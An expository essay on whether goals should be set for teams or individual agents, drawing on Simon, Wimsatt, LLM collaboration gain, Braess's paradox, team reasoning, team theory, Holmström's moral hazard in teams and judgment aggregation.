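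In Simon's example, a watchmaker has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Hora needs 111 assemblies for each watch, but he completes each assembly about nine times out of ten and loses about five parts' work when he fails. Tempus completes a watch only 44 times in a million attempts, by Simon's figures, and loses about 100 parts' work each time he fails. Simon estimated from these figures that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

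Simon's estimate is a little rough because it counts about five parts per attempt for Hora, although most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten. An exact calculation gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio closer to 2,000. At ten seconds a step, Hora would need a little over three hours per watch, while Tempus would have to work day and night for almost nine months.

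Hora's advantage depends heavily on how likely interruptions are. If the chance of one is only 1 in 1,000, Tempus takes about one and a half times as long as Hora. Without interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because he puts together 1,000 pieces while Hora puts together 1,110, counting the units he must join.

Simon concluded that complex things evolve much faster if they pass through stable stages, though he warned against taking the parable's numbers literally for biology. The parable is a good reason to expect complex things to have subsystems, but a weaker reason to expect that we can study them separately. Hora's units hold together on the bench, but this doesn't show that they interact weakly in a running watch, where one jammed wheel can stop everything.

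Simon himself also suggested that we may fail to notice important systems that are not organised hierarchically, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have. He thought evolution was at least half the reason the world looks hierarchical, but he left open how much of the rest is due to what we are able to notice. This weakens the argument from the past success of analysis, since the problems scientists have solved may be mostly those that could be separated into parts.

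Simon described a complex system as one in which inferring the properties of the whole is "not a trivial matter", even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. He wrote that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". Bedau's weak emergence is a stricter version of this idea, because it requires that there be no shortcut for inferring the properties of the whole.

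### Four conditions for a mere aggregate

Near-decomposability concerns how strongly the parts of a system interact. The philosopher William Wimsatt asks a narrower question, about one property of the system at a time. He counts a property as a mere aggregate of the parts only if it meets four conditions:

1. It stays the same when parts change places or when someone swaps them for similar parts.
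2. It changes only in amount when someone adds or removes parts.
3. It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and regroups the parts.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in any way that affects it.

The weight of a pair of robots meets all four conditions, and a team's total output sometimes does too. Suppose five typists each have a computer and a separate pile of work, and each types 20 pages a day. Their total is 100 pages, even if they exchange desks or divide into two groups. A sixth typist of the same speed raises it to 120. If the typists have to share one computer, they get in each other's way, so the total no longer meets the fourth condition.

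The second pair of rescue robots, which avoid each other's areas, find 16 survivors together, and this total fails three of the four conditions. It fails the first because the total falls to 10 if the engineer swaps them for two robots that always go to area A, although all four robots have the same solo score and so look like similar parts. It fails the third because, if the engineer regroups the original two as separate teams of one, out of each other's sight, both go to area A and again find only 10. It fails the fourth because each robot's presence can send the other to a different area. The total meets the second condition, since it remains a number of survivors whatever the size of the team. A pair of robots that carries a long beam might fail even this condition, because one robot alone would have no carrying to measure.

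Wimsatt considers a property emergent to some degree if it fails any of the conditions, meaning that it depends on how the parts are organised. He thinks this is compatible with explaining the property in terms of the parts and their organisation.

The parts of a system can interact strongly even when some of the system's properties are mere aggregates. Heat flows among the four rooms all the time, but if the rooms are the same size, their total heat is the sum of the heat in each, however they are grouped. The flow does not affect the total because what one room loses another gains. It does affect how warm the warmest room will be at time 3, which an investigator can't work out from the rooms taken one by one. Testing the fourth condition therefore requires asking whether the interaction affects the property in question, not just whether the parts interact.

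The answer can also depend on how the investigator divides the system. Imagine a workshop with two cutters and two sewers. Each cutter works with one sewer, and each pair makes 20 shirts a day, but a cutter or sewer alone finishes none. If the investigator treats each person as a part, the solo outputs add up to zero, while the workshop makes 40 shirts. If each pair is a part, the outputs add up to the full 40, and a third pair would bring the total to 60. So a holist who tests the people one at a time and an analyst who tests the pairs can both be right.

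Wimsatt's conditions replace the general question about wholes and parts with one that has a definite answer once someone names a property and a way of dividing the system. They also partly support holists, because checking them usually requires observing the system in more than one arrangement.

### Studying design factors one at a time

The same dispute has come up among researchers who build teams of large language models (LLMs), which generate text. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain that designers of these teams still rely on blind trial and error. They propose to find out which features of a design help. These features, which they call factors, include the number of agents, how much the agents differ, how they are organised and how they communicate.

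They also propose a measure, the collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the team's performance, and Φ_S is the best performance of a single agent with the same total budget, for instance the same amount of text to process. If the team solves 75 problems out of 100 and the single agent solves 60, Γ is 75/60, or 1.25. This ratio is meant to separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of a larger budget. It also gives "more than the sum of its parts" the kind of definite meaning that Nagel wanted, though an unusual one, because it compares the team with one agent given the same total budget, not with the sum of the agents' separate results.

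To judge a factor, the designer changes it and checks whether performance improves. If it does, and Γ is reliably above 1, the factor counts as a real contributor to collaboration. Fan and colleagues class factors that do not bring Γ clearly above 1 as negative, and treat this as a signal to prune them.

Analysts argue that researchers must identify individual factors before they can see how those factors interact, just as biologists study individual genes to understand the complexity of life. This is their response to an objection they anticipate from systems theory, that breaking a team down into factors loses sight of emergence.

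Part of this answer works, and for a better reason than the comparison with genes. A communication structure is a relation between agents, and the designer tests it by running the whole team rather than each agent alone, so the usual objection to studying isolated parts does not apply.

The comparison with genes is less helpful to their case. Geneticists do disable genes one at a time, but they also disable them in combination, because the effect of one gene can depend on another. Fan and colleagues themselves describe the factors as interacting, yet their procedure sorts each factor on its own. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a single agent solves 60 problems, and a designer of a team with the same budget can let the agents exchange messages, give them different roles, or do both:

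| Team design | Problems solved | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 1.00 |
| Messages only | 57 | 0.95 |
| Different roles only | 54 | 0.90 |
| Messages and different roles | 75 | 1.25 |

Messages between identical agents use up the budget without adding much, and specialists who can't communicate can't combine their work. A designer who starts with neither communication nor specialization and tries each separately will therefore reject both, while one who starts with both and removes one at a time will conclude that both are essential. A designer's judgment of each factor thus depends on what else is in the design. In Wimsatt's terms, the team's performance is not a mere aggregate of the factors, because each makes the other more useful.

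Even with a single factor, a useful change to a poor team can also be classed as negative, because Γ measures the whole team. If the change raises the team's score from 45 to 55, Γ rises from 0.75 to about 0.92, which is still below 1.

Testing combinations would deal with the first problem, but it can take many trials. Ten factors, each present or absent, make 1,024 possible designs. If the factors formed five pairs and interacted only within each pair, the designer could test the four versions of each pair in a total of 20 trials.

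Simon gave a more extreme example, a safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time and needs only about 500. Fan and colleagues' procedure would work well if the best setting for each design factor could also be found separately. To find out whether it can, researchers will have to test at least some of the factors in combination.

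## Why set the goal for the team

Holists and analysts agree that the relations between parts can matter, and anyone who accepts that much can build an argument about goals on it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The outcome that matters depends on combinations of the agents' actions.
2. A goal that refers only to one agent's own performance cannot capture the value of those combinations.
3. Success must therefore be defined over the joint outcome.

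The first premise is true of the rescue robots, because what one of them adds depends on where the other goes. The second is also true in a strict sense, because the engineer cannot give each robot a score that depends only on where that robot goes and have the two scores always add up to the number of survivors found. There are two missions in which both robots go to the same place and two in which they split up. In each pair of missions, each robot goes once to A and once to B, so the scores would have to add up to the same total for both pairs. But the robots find 10 + 6 = 16 people in the first pair and 16 + 16 = 32 in the second.

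Such scores do exist for the typists who each have their own computer, since the pages each one types add up to the total. When the first premise is false, as it is here, defining success over the joint outcome changes nothing.

The conclusion is that success should be judged at the level of the team. It does not follow that every agent should pursue the team's goal directly, though people often infer this. Scores based on each robot's own movements can't reproduce the value of every combination of movements, but they can still lead the robots to the best one. For example, if one robot is ordered to search A and the other to search B, they find all 16 survivors, although neither considers the total.

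The argument for the fourth statement also has to assume that agents who pursue the team's goal directly achieve more of it than agents who pursue something narrower. This is sometimes true. When one robot broke down, its partner did better if it could respond to the loss than if it had fixed orders. But the assumption depends on how particular agents behave in particular conditions, and it doesn't follow from holism.

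### Good for the department, bad for the firm

Operations researchers, who use scientific methods to help armies and firms make decisions, ran into this problem in the early 1950s. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, the economist Charles Hitch (1953) complained that they usually adopted the first plausible measure of success that came to mind. He thought this could make their work worse than useless, because even a correct calculation answers the wrong question if it uses the wrong measure.

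In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), Roland McKean elaborated on Hitch's paper. He used "sub-optimization" to mean choosing among a fairly narrow list of options at any administrative level below the highest. Every large organisation has to do this, since its top managers can't make all the decisions. But a department can become more efficient by its own test while the firm makes less money.

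One of McKean's examples was a sales department that tries to maximise sales per dollar of selling expense. Such a department might have to choose between spending $10,000 to sell $200,000 worth of goods and spending $50,000 to sell $600,000 worth. The first plan brings in $20 per dollar spent and the second only $12, so the department would choose the first. If the goods cost half their price to make, the firm would earn $90,000 from the first plan but $250,000 from the second. McKean warned against such ratios and preferred gains minus costs. He also wanted each department to count the costs and benefits its decisions create elsewhere in the firm.

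In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch (1956) examined his fellow researcher Koopman's suggestion to judge an anti-submarine formation by the probability that it would stop enemy submarines from penetrating its screen. Hitch pointed out that the navy could probably do best on this measure by keeping all its ships in harbour. Ruling that out would seem to favour very dense screens, but there would be few of them, perhaps too few to move enough shipping across the Atlantic. The formations existed to keep shipping moving, so a good measure had to be consistent with that purpose. He advised researchers to distrust any measure that needs constraint after constraint to avoid absurd results.

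These examples support the claim that somebody should judge success by the joint outcome, but not the claim that everyone should be given the joint goal, which neither Hitch nor McKean recommended. Hitch said that researchers must cut their problems down to a workable size, and the point of his 1953 article was that they could still reach valid conclusions if they chose their measures carefully. McKean hoped that prices inside an organisation might sometimes help its units make choices that suit the whole. The US Navy had begun selling clothing and printing to military units instead of providing them free, so that the units would take account of what these things cost. He thought soldiers who bought their clothes from an allowance would look after them much as the Defense Department wished. But their choices might suit the Department less well if they also had to buy their rifles and hand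 grenades from that allowance.

Writers differ on how often improving parts separately fails to help the whole. In The Systems Thinker's *A Lifetime of Systems Thinking*, Russell Ackoff says only that this can happen, and that the whole may even get worse. His usual example was putting a Rolls-Royce engine in a Hyundai, which can leave the car unable to run. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Suboptimization*, solving every lower-level problem usually fails to produce the best result at the higher level. In a talk quoted in *Systems thinking and quality*, Ackoff told his audience they could be "absolutely sure" that a programme of improving parts separately would not improve the whole. That can't be right as a general rule, because a typist with her own computer who learns to type faster raises the office's total output. But separate improvements can fail to improve the whole, and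 that is enough to justify judging the joint outcome.

### A free road that slows everyone down

The sales department had a badly chosen goal, but the joint result can also be poor when each agent's goal is sensible for that agent. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described such a case in 1968, and a version with 4,000 drivers is now a standard example.

The drivers all travel from the same start to the same destination, through one of two towns, North and South. The route through North begins with a narrow road and ends with a wide one, while the route through South has the wide road first. A wide road takes 45 minutes however many people use it, and a narrow road takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. If 2,000 drivers take each route, everyone spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, or 65 minutes in all, and nobody can save time by switching.

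The authorities then open a link from North to South that takes no time at all. A driver can now take the narrow road to North, cross to South and take the other narrow road from there. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than a wide one. Everyone therefore uses both narrow roads and spends 80 minutes travelling. Switching back to an old route would take a driver 85 minutes. Each driver has picked the fastest route available, but the trip takes everyone 15 minutes longer than before the link opened.

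A planner who cared about total travelling time could close the link and bring everyone back to 65 minutes. It would be slightly better to keep the link open and send just 500 drivers across it, with 1,750 on each of the old routes. Each narrow road would then carry 2,250 drivers and take 22.5 minutes. Drivers who used the link would need 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, an average of about 64.7.

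This can work even if the drivers don't share the planner's aim. Under the planner's arrangement, a driver on a narrow road spends 22.5 minutes on it and delays each of the others by a hundredth of a minute, which adds up to another 22.5 minutes. If a toll makes drivers give that delay as much weight as their own time, a narrow road is equivalent to 45 minutes, the same as a wide one, and nobody has a reason to leave the assigned route. McKean mentioned this remedy when he compared departments to factories whose smoke raises other people's laundry bills. He said economists wanted firms to feel the major indirect costs of what they do. Somebody has to consider everyone's travel time to set the toll, but each driver can still choose the route that is best for them.

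The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved a limit on how much time drivers lose by choosing their own fastest routes. If the delay on every road is constant or rises in a straight line with traffic, they spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible plan, however large the network. In Braess's network they spend 80 minutes instead of 64.7, about 24 per cent more. For many purposes the extra time might be acceptable if it avoids having to plan everyone's journey.

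The guarantee disappears if delays rise more steeply. Suppose two roads lead to the same place. One always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour if everyone uses it and less otherwise. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, and spend an hour. If its delay rises in proportion to traffic, the best plan puts half the drivers on each road and cuts the average to 45 minutes, so the selfish drivers take a third longer than they need to. But if the delay rises with the tenth power of traffic, moving even a few drivers elsewhere speeds up the road greatly. The best plan then averages about 17 minutes, and the selfish drivers take three and a half times as long. The case for coordinating agents thus depends on how sharply they interfere with one another, which an engineer can often measure.

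### Agents who agree and still lack a reason

The drivers' interests conflict, but the game that theorists call Hi-Lo is a reason to doubt that giving all the agents the same goal would solve the problem. Suppose the survivors in both areas are now trapped under rubble that takes two robots to lift. If both robots go to A, they free 10 people; if both go to B, they free 6; and if they split up, they free nobody. Each robot's score is the total number of people freed, so they have the same goal, but they must choose where to go without communicating.

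Gold and Sugden (2007) argue in *Theories of Team Agency* that perfectly rational players cannot deduce the seemingly obvious answer, that both should go to A, even if they know each other to be rational. In standard game theory, each player chooses whatever gives the best result given what the other is likely to do. If the second robot will go to A with probability p, the first robot gets 10p on average by going to A and 6(1 − p) by going to B, so A is better only if p is above 3/8. But the second robot faces the same calculation about the first. If each expects the other to go to A, both are right to go there. The same is true of B, and assuming that both are rational does not rule that outcome out.

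The puzzle is unchanged if each robot counts the other's score as well as its own. The values become 20 for meeting at A, 12 for meeting at B and 0 otherwise.

Gold and Sugden report that in experiments with neutral labels for the two options, the overwhelming majority of people choose the better one. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, who developed their theories separately, both concluded that people in this position can ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". Someone who reasons this way, which they called team reasoning, works out which combination of actions is best for the team and then does her part.

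Gold and Sugden set the reasoning out in steps. A robot that used it would start from these premises:

1. I am a member of this pair.
2. It is common knowledge in the pair that each of us identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge that each of us wants to free as many people as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that our both going to A, and nothing else, achieves this.

To identify with a group is to think of it as a single agent with a single objective. Suppose two robots identify with their team and this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Each robot can then compare whole combinations of actions without first predicting what its partner will do. If the best combination for the team has a robot going to A, that robot would conclude that it should go to A. Gold and Sugden point out that ordinary individual reasoning has the same form,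 with a group of one. They argue that if this reasoning is valid, the version for two should be valid as well.

They also apply the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in Gold's *Team Reasoning*, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play once, anonymously and for money. Unlike in Hi-Lo, standard theory gives each player an answer here, which is to defect, and a team reasoner has to set aside a personal advantage to reject it.

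### Other explanations of the obvious choice

A simpler account is that people treat the other player as unpredictable. A robot that assumes its partner is equally likely to go to A or B will value A at 5 and B at 3, so it will choose A without any thought of "we". Gold and Sugden accept that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality predict the better option, but object that nobody should need to assume imperfect reasoning to explain a choice in such a transparent game. They have a point, since two robots that reason this way will both go to A, and each will be wrong to think the other equally likely to choose B. But the objection is stronger against a theory of ideal reasoning than against a description of people, who often do reason imperfectly. Both accounts predict A, so the experiments on simple Hi-Lo games cannot show which is right.

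People may also have learned from experience to choose the better option, A, but this explanation is limited because the results of each choice depend on how many others already make it. If only 30 per cent of a population went to A, going there would free 3 people on average and going to B would free 4.2, so people who learned from results would drift towards B. They would learn to choose A only if more than three in eight already went there.

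Game theorists can also add a rule that rational players choose whichever stable combination is best for all of them. The rule picks A. But an individual might ask why she should follow it, and the natural reply is that it is best for both of them, which already answers the question about "us". Gold describes a related proposal, virtual bargaining, in which people work out what they would agree on if they could negotiate, and then do it. Its proponents offer it as an account of what thinking as "we" consists of, so it competes more with Bacharach's version than with the general idea.

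Team reasoning may be the best account of Hi-Lo, but that doesn't mean every agent ought to use it. Gold notes that neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks a person can choose to reason as a team member on the grounds that it serves her goals. Bacharach thought that features of the situation cause people to see a problem as "ours", much as they might see a drawing one way or another. Anyone who sees the problem this way will aim to do her part in what is best for the group, even if some members don't see it this way. Sugden treats team reasoning as a choice, but his team reasoner acts on it only if she has some assurance that the others will do the same.

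The philosopher Susan Hurley thought such a choice could be rational, since an individual can recognise that a group could bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could bring about alone. Gold objects that Hurley is judging the group by the individual's goals, and that once groups can be agents too, it is unclear why the individual's goals should come first. This is more of a problem for people than for robots, because an engineer who writes both robots' programs can tell both to go to A. But robots face the same problem if they come from different manufacturers, or if they have to work out for themselves what to do in a situation nobody planned for.

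Team reasoners also need to know what their team wants. This is obvious in Hi-Lo but not in Braess's network. Compared with closing the link, the plan with the lowest total time shortens the trip by 20 minutes for 500 drivers and lengthens it by 2.5 minutes for the other 3,500. Many papers on team reasoning assume that a team maximises its members' average result, and drivers with that goal would accept the plan. Sugden prefers to think of teams as cooperating for mutual advantage, so that no member will take part if it leaves her worse off. He measures this against what each person can guarantee herself. With the link open, that is a trip of 80 minutes, so even the slower drivers gain. If the drivers instead compare the plan with the 65 minutes they used to spend, most of them lose. So agents told to pursue the team's goal may still disagree about what it is.

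### What makes a group a team

Three research traditions treat the team as the unit, but they differ on what its members must share. The team theory of Marschak and Radner assumes that members agree completely about the aim. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) adapts this theory for groups of computer programs. All members share a single reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of a state of the world and the actions of all the agents. Each agent therefore has the team's goal by definition, so team theory isn't independent evidence that agents ought to have it.

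The theorist then looks for the best set of decision rules for the whole team. In Hi-Lo that search leads straight to A, because the theorist compares combinations from the outside. Checking only whether each robot's rule is best given the other's would not be enough, since both going to B passes that test. (Radner found mathematical conditions under which this kind of trap can't occur, but Hi-Lo doesn't meet them.)

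Finding the best rules can be very hard, even when everyone agrees on the goal. Pynadath and Tambe prove that designing an optimal team without communication is, in general, NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every such problem in polynomial time. If the agents can communicate freely, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists think is easier but still hard.

In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's joint intentions theory, agents are a team only if they are jointly committed to a goal, not merely if they want the same result. The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that it is impossible, or that it is no longer worth pursuing. An agent that privately finds out one of these things must tell its teammates rather than simply drop the goal.

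The difference shows when sending a message uses up time or other resources. Say that both robots have set off for A, and the first arrives to find that another crew has already rescued everyone there. The two robots could still free the 6 people at B if both went. Under joint intentions theory, the first robot must tell its partner. Under team theory, it should do so only if the expected gain is greater than the loss from sending the message. Suppose sending it takes time in which the robots could have freed one more person. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the partner will notice by itself and head for B, the message frees only 0.6 more people on average, so the robot should stay silent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the message frees 3 more on average, so the robot should send it.

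Pynadath and Tambe criticise joint intentions theory for ignoring such costs. In their view, mutual belief matters only as far as it improves the team's results. They compared two systems based on the theory with the best possible policy in a simulated example. One, by the computer scientist Nick Jennings, did well in many versions of the example, but rival methods could do better in others. The other, STEAM, which Tambe had designed to be selective about communication, still tended to send unnecessary messages in a significant range of cases.

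This comparison applies team theory's standard to joint commitments and assumes that the members are already selfless. Commitments have another use for people who can't assume this about each other. If two people have openly committed to going to A, each has a reason to expect the other there. The players in Hi-Lo lacked such a reason, and Sugden thinks team reasoners need this kind of assurance.

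Erik Hollnagel and David Woods's theory of joint cognitive systems treats a person and the machine they work with as one system that does the task. Xu and Gao (2024), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, build on it to describe teams of humans and AI systems. They say that performance depends on how well the two work together and not just on how well either one performs. For example, partly automated cars are usually classified by what the car can do, and the driving is divided between car and driver accordingly, but Xu and Gao want designers to plan for the two to drive together. They also insist that the human should lead and have final authority, a condition with no counterpart in a team whose members all share one reward function.

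Xu and Gao present this as a framework that still needs testing, and they acknowledge that current AI systems are far from meeting the criteria for effective teammates. But a designer can judge a person and a machine as one unit without deciding whether the machine has goals or can make commitments. For example, driving software might handle 99 per cent of a journey and give the driver two seconds' warning before handing over the rest. A version that hands over earlier and more often would do less of the driving and score worse when tested alone, but the car might crash less often. The designer has to measure the driver and the software together to find that out, and can then improve the result by changing only the length of the warning.

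## Why set goals for each agent

People gain or lose by what they do for a group, and so do the firms and agencies that own the robots and programs in it. Software does not, so a designer can change how driving software hands over to the driver without asking what the software stands to gain. People, firms and agencies may also disagree about the facts, belong to several groups at once, or have to answer to a court or an employer for their own conduct. The case for individual goals is strongest under these conditions, and the most exact argument for them comes from the economics of shared effort.

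### Four people and one shared output

In a simple example, four people run a business together. Each chooses a level of effort, e, which adds e to the output and costs that person e²/2, with both measured in money. The surplus is the output minus all four costs. Extra effort adds to output at a rate of 1 and to cost at a rate of e, so it raises the surplus until e reaches 1. If everyone chooses 1, the output is 4, the costs total 2 and the surplus is 2.

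Now suppose that nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so the four agree to split the output equally. Someone who works a little harder bears the whole extra cost but receives only a quarter of the extra output, so each person does best to stop at an effort of 0.25. When all four do this, the output is 1, the total cost is 0.125 and the surplus is only 0.875. Each person ends up with about 0.22 instead of 0.5.

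Nobody can fix this alone. If the other three each put in an effort of 1, the fourth gets 0.5 by doing the same but 0.78 by dropping to 0.25. Economists call this free riding, and use "moral hazard" for the wider problem of people taking less care because others can't observe what they do.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that dividing the output differently would not help. In his model, people care only about their money and their effort, each extra unit of money is worth the same to them, and everyone can observe the total output but not who produced it. He proved that under any rule for sharing out the whole output, at least one member would gain by departing from the efficient level of effort while the others kept to it.

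In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes named after the article, Border (2004) explains the idea behind the proof. To illustrate it with the four partners, suppose all of them work at 1 and then one cuts back to 0.9. That partner saves 0.095 in effort, and output falls by 0.1. To deter this, the rule must cut the partner's pay by at least 0.095. But nobody knows who slacked, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by at least that much, or 0.38 in all. Since the rule must also pay out all of the remaining 3.9, total pay can fall by only 0.1, so no rule can meet both requirements.

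The difficulty arises because the partners have interests of their own and can't see one another's effort. It does not come from holism. Each person's effort adds the same amount to the output whatever the others do, so the output meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions for a mere aggregate. If the partners could measure each person's contribution and pay for it separately, each would choose 1 and the surplus would be 2. An individual goal would then do better than a share in the team's result. This works because the contributions add up, but where they don't, as with Braess's drivers, sensible individual goals can leave everyone worse off. If all four partners cared about the surplus itself, as team theory assumes, they would also choose 1, however they split the output.

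Free riding gets worse as the group grows:

| Members | Effort of each with equal shares | Surplus with equal shares | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 |

The surplus with equal shares never reaches 1, however many people join. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, likewise find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer observes only joint output. They say that American survey data on employment fit this result.

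### Paying only for success

Holmström's remedy is to stop promising the partners the whole output regardless of how much they produce. In the example, each partner could receive 1 if the output reaches 4 and nothing if it falls short. A partner who expects the others to work at 1 then nets 0.5 by doing the same, and can't net more than zero by doing less. If everyone works at 1, the partners still divide the full 4.

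This contract sets a team-level goal, since each person's pay depends only on the team's output. Holmström's theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that team goals can work even when people are selfish. It shows only that a team can't both reward its members by the joint result alone and always share out everything it makes.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes several drawbacks of this remedy. If the output is 3.9, the partners must give up all of it because they are 0.1 short, and all four would then rather tear up the contract and share the money. To hold themselves to the contract, they need an outsider who will take the money. Holmström saw this as a new role for the employer, and concluded that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that share out everything.

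But the outsider then gains when the team fails. In the example, an outside owner gets nothing if output reaches 4, but gets 3.9 if it falls just short. A secret payment of 0.91 would be enough to persuade one partner to cut back to 0.9, and the owner would keep almost 3.

Under the contract, it is also stable for nobody to work, just as it is stable in Hi-Lo for both robots to go to the worse area. A partner who expects the others to do nothing would have to produce all 4 alone, at a cost of 8, to earn a bonus of 1. The model also leaves out luck. In a real business, a week of bad weather could leave four hard-working people with no pay.

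Rasmusen found an exception to Holmström's theorem for people who dislike risk. Under what he called a "massacre" contract, if output is too low, a lottery picks one member to receive everything, and the rest get nothing or even pay a fine. With no fines, a partner who cuts back to 0.9 gives up a certain 1 for a one-in-four chance of 3.9, worth 0.975 on average. Someone indifferent to risk would still slack to save the effort, but a cautious enough person would not. The members always keep the whole output among themselves, and Rasmusen proved that if any contract with this property can produce efficient effort, the massacre contract can.

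Partners who expect to keep working together may not need such contracts. Suppose they agree to split the output equally and each work at 1, but to go back to 0.25 for good if the output ever falls short. A partner who slacks gains about 0.28 in that round, then loses about 0.28 in every later round. Nobody has a reason to slack as long as there is always at least an even chance of another round.

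Even a little information about individuals helps too. Miller (1997) showed that if one partner can see what at least one other does, and reports on it, the team can divide its whole output among its members in a way that still sustains efficient effort. The incentive argument for individual goals is therefore clearest where someone can easily observe individual contributions and the members don't expect to meet again.

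### Members who disagree

Even people who want to do their part may disagree about what the team should do. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives an example from professional cycling, where each rider knows things about his own fitness that the others don't. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team's managers had the riders support a contender for the overall title on a day when the contender was unwell and Cavendish was strong.

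A team could pool its members' opinions by voting, but the results may contradict one another. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must decide whether to send a crew into a damaged building. They agree to send one only if someone is alive inside (p) and the building is safe to enter (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cal | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

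Each person's opinions are consistent, yet most people believe that someone is alive, most believe that the building is safe, and most believe that these are not both true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where one majority of judges can find that a contract was valid, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant is not liable.

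*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an even starker case. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. But each worker rejects one of these claims, so all three vote against the purchase. If the group reasoned from its majority opinions, it would buy the device even though every member opposes buying it.

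List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group that must decide on at least two separate statements and on their conjunction. It says that no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent opinions from the members;
- give every member equal weight;
- decide each statement by the members' opinions on that statement alone, using the same rule for all of them;
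- always give the group a complete and consistent set of opinions.

The table is enough to prove this for three people. If the team's acceptance of each statement depends only on how many people accept it, then two acceptances are either enough or not. If two are enough, the team contradicts itself by accepting p, q and "not both", which Ben and Cal accept. If two are not enough, the team doesn't accept "not both", so to have a complete set of opinions it must accept that both are true. But it can't accept p, because only two people do, so it contradicts itself in this case too.

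List and Pettit argue that groups, like individuals, can be relied on to have consistent goals if they stop deciding every statement by a separate vote. Ann, Ben and Cal could vote only on p and q and let those answers settle the rest. They would then send in the crew, even though two of them oppose it. Or they could vote only on whether to send the crew, and keep it out. The group's position on a statement can thus differ from what most of its members think, and in this sense the group has a view of its own.

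Neither method is always more cautious. In a case from Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), a court must order a retrial if the evidence was inadmissible or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the claim about evidence, another accepts only the claim about the confession, and the third accepts neither. If the judges vote on each claim, both claims fail and there is no retrial. If they vote on the outcome, they order a retrial by two to one, so whoever chooses the method can choose the result.

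Past decisions can bind a group in a similar way. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, when it considers whether to cut other spending, it must either keep its earlier promises in mind or revise them, regardless of what most members would prefer on that question alone.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting avoids this dilemma if the members can line up so that, for every statement, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. If Cal also thought the building unsafe, the order Ann, Ben, Cal would meet this condition, and the majority would accept p, reject q and keep the crew out without contradiction.

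Philosophers disagree about what such results imply about the nature of groups. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, denies that results like these show group agency to be irreducible to the agency of individuals. Someone choosing goals does not need to settle that question. The dilemma is a serious objection to assuming that a team whose members disagree already has a goal for everyone to adopt, but it does not apply to a goal that an owner or engineer sets from outside, since nobody then has to combine the members' opinions.

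### One person, several goals

In *Teams Won't Solve This Problem*, DeChurch and Zaccaro (2010) observe that many researchers define a team as people who share a goal, and then assume that individual and team goals agree. They argue that large organisations often do not fit this definition because their members have mixed motives. Someone responding to a hurricane, for example, must divide limited time and effort among personal goals, their crew's goals and those of the whole operation.

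DeChurch and Zaccaro call such an operation a multiteam system. It consists of two or more teams that pursue different immediate goals but share at least one longer-term goal and depend on one another to reach it. After a car accident, for instance, firefighters free the victim from the wreck and surgeons operate later, but both teams are trying to save the victim's life.

The teams' own goals can fit together well or conflict. Luciano, DeChurch and Mathieu (2018), in *Multiteam Systems*, contrast two projects in American towns. In one, the council, designers, builders, veterans and fundraisers all wanted a simple war memorial within a set budget. In the other, a plan to expand a high school divided people who wanted upscale facilities from those who did not want the tax increase. Luciano and colleagues expect such conflicts to make other divisions worse, because the teams have little reason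 to bridge them.

People who all accept a goal may still not know what it requires them to do. The National Research Council's *Multiteam Systems as the Context for Individuals and Teams* (2014) describes Task Force Phoenix, in which American and allied soldiers worked with the host country's army and police to make local people safer. The police thought their job was to arrest "bad guys" and bring them to justice, while the soldiers thought theirs was to defeat them so they could no longer fight. A joint patrol told only to improve security would not know which to do.

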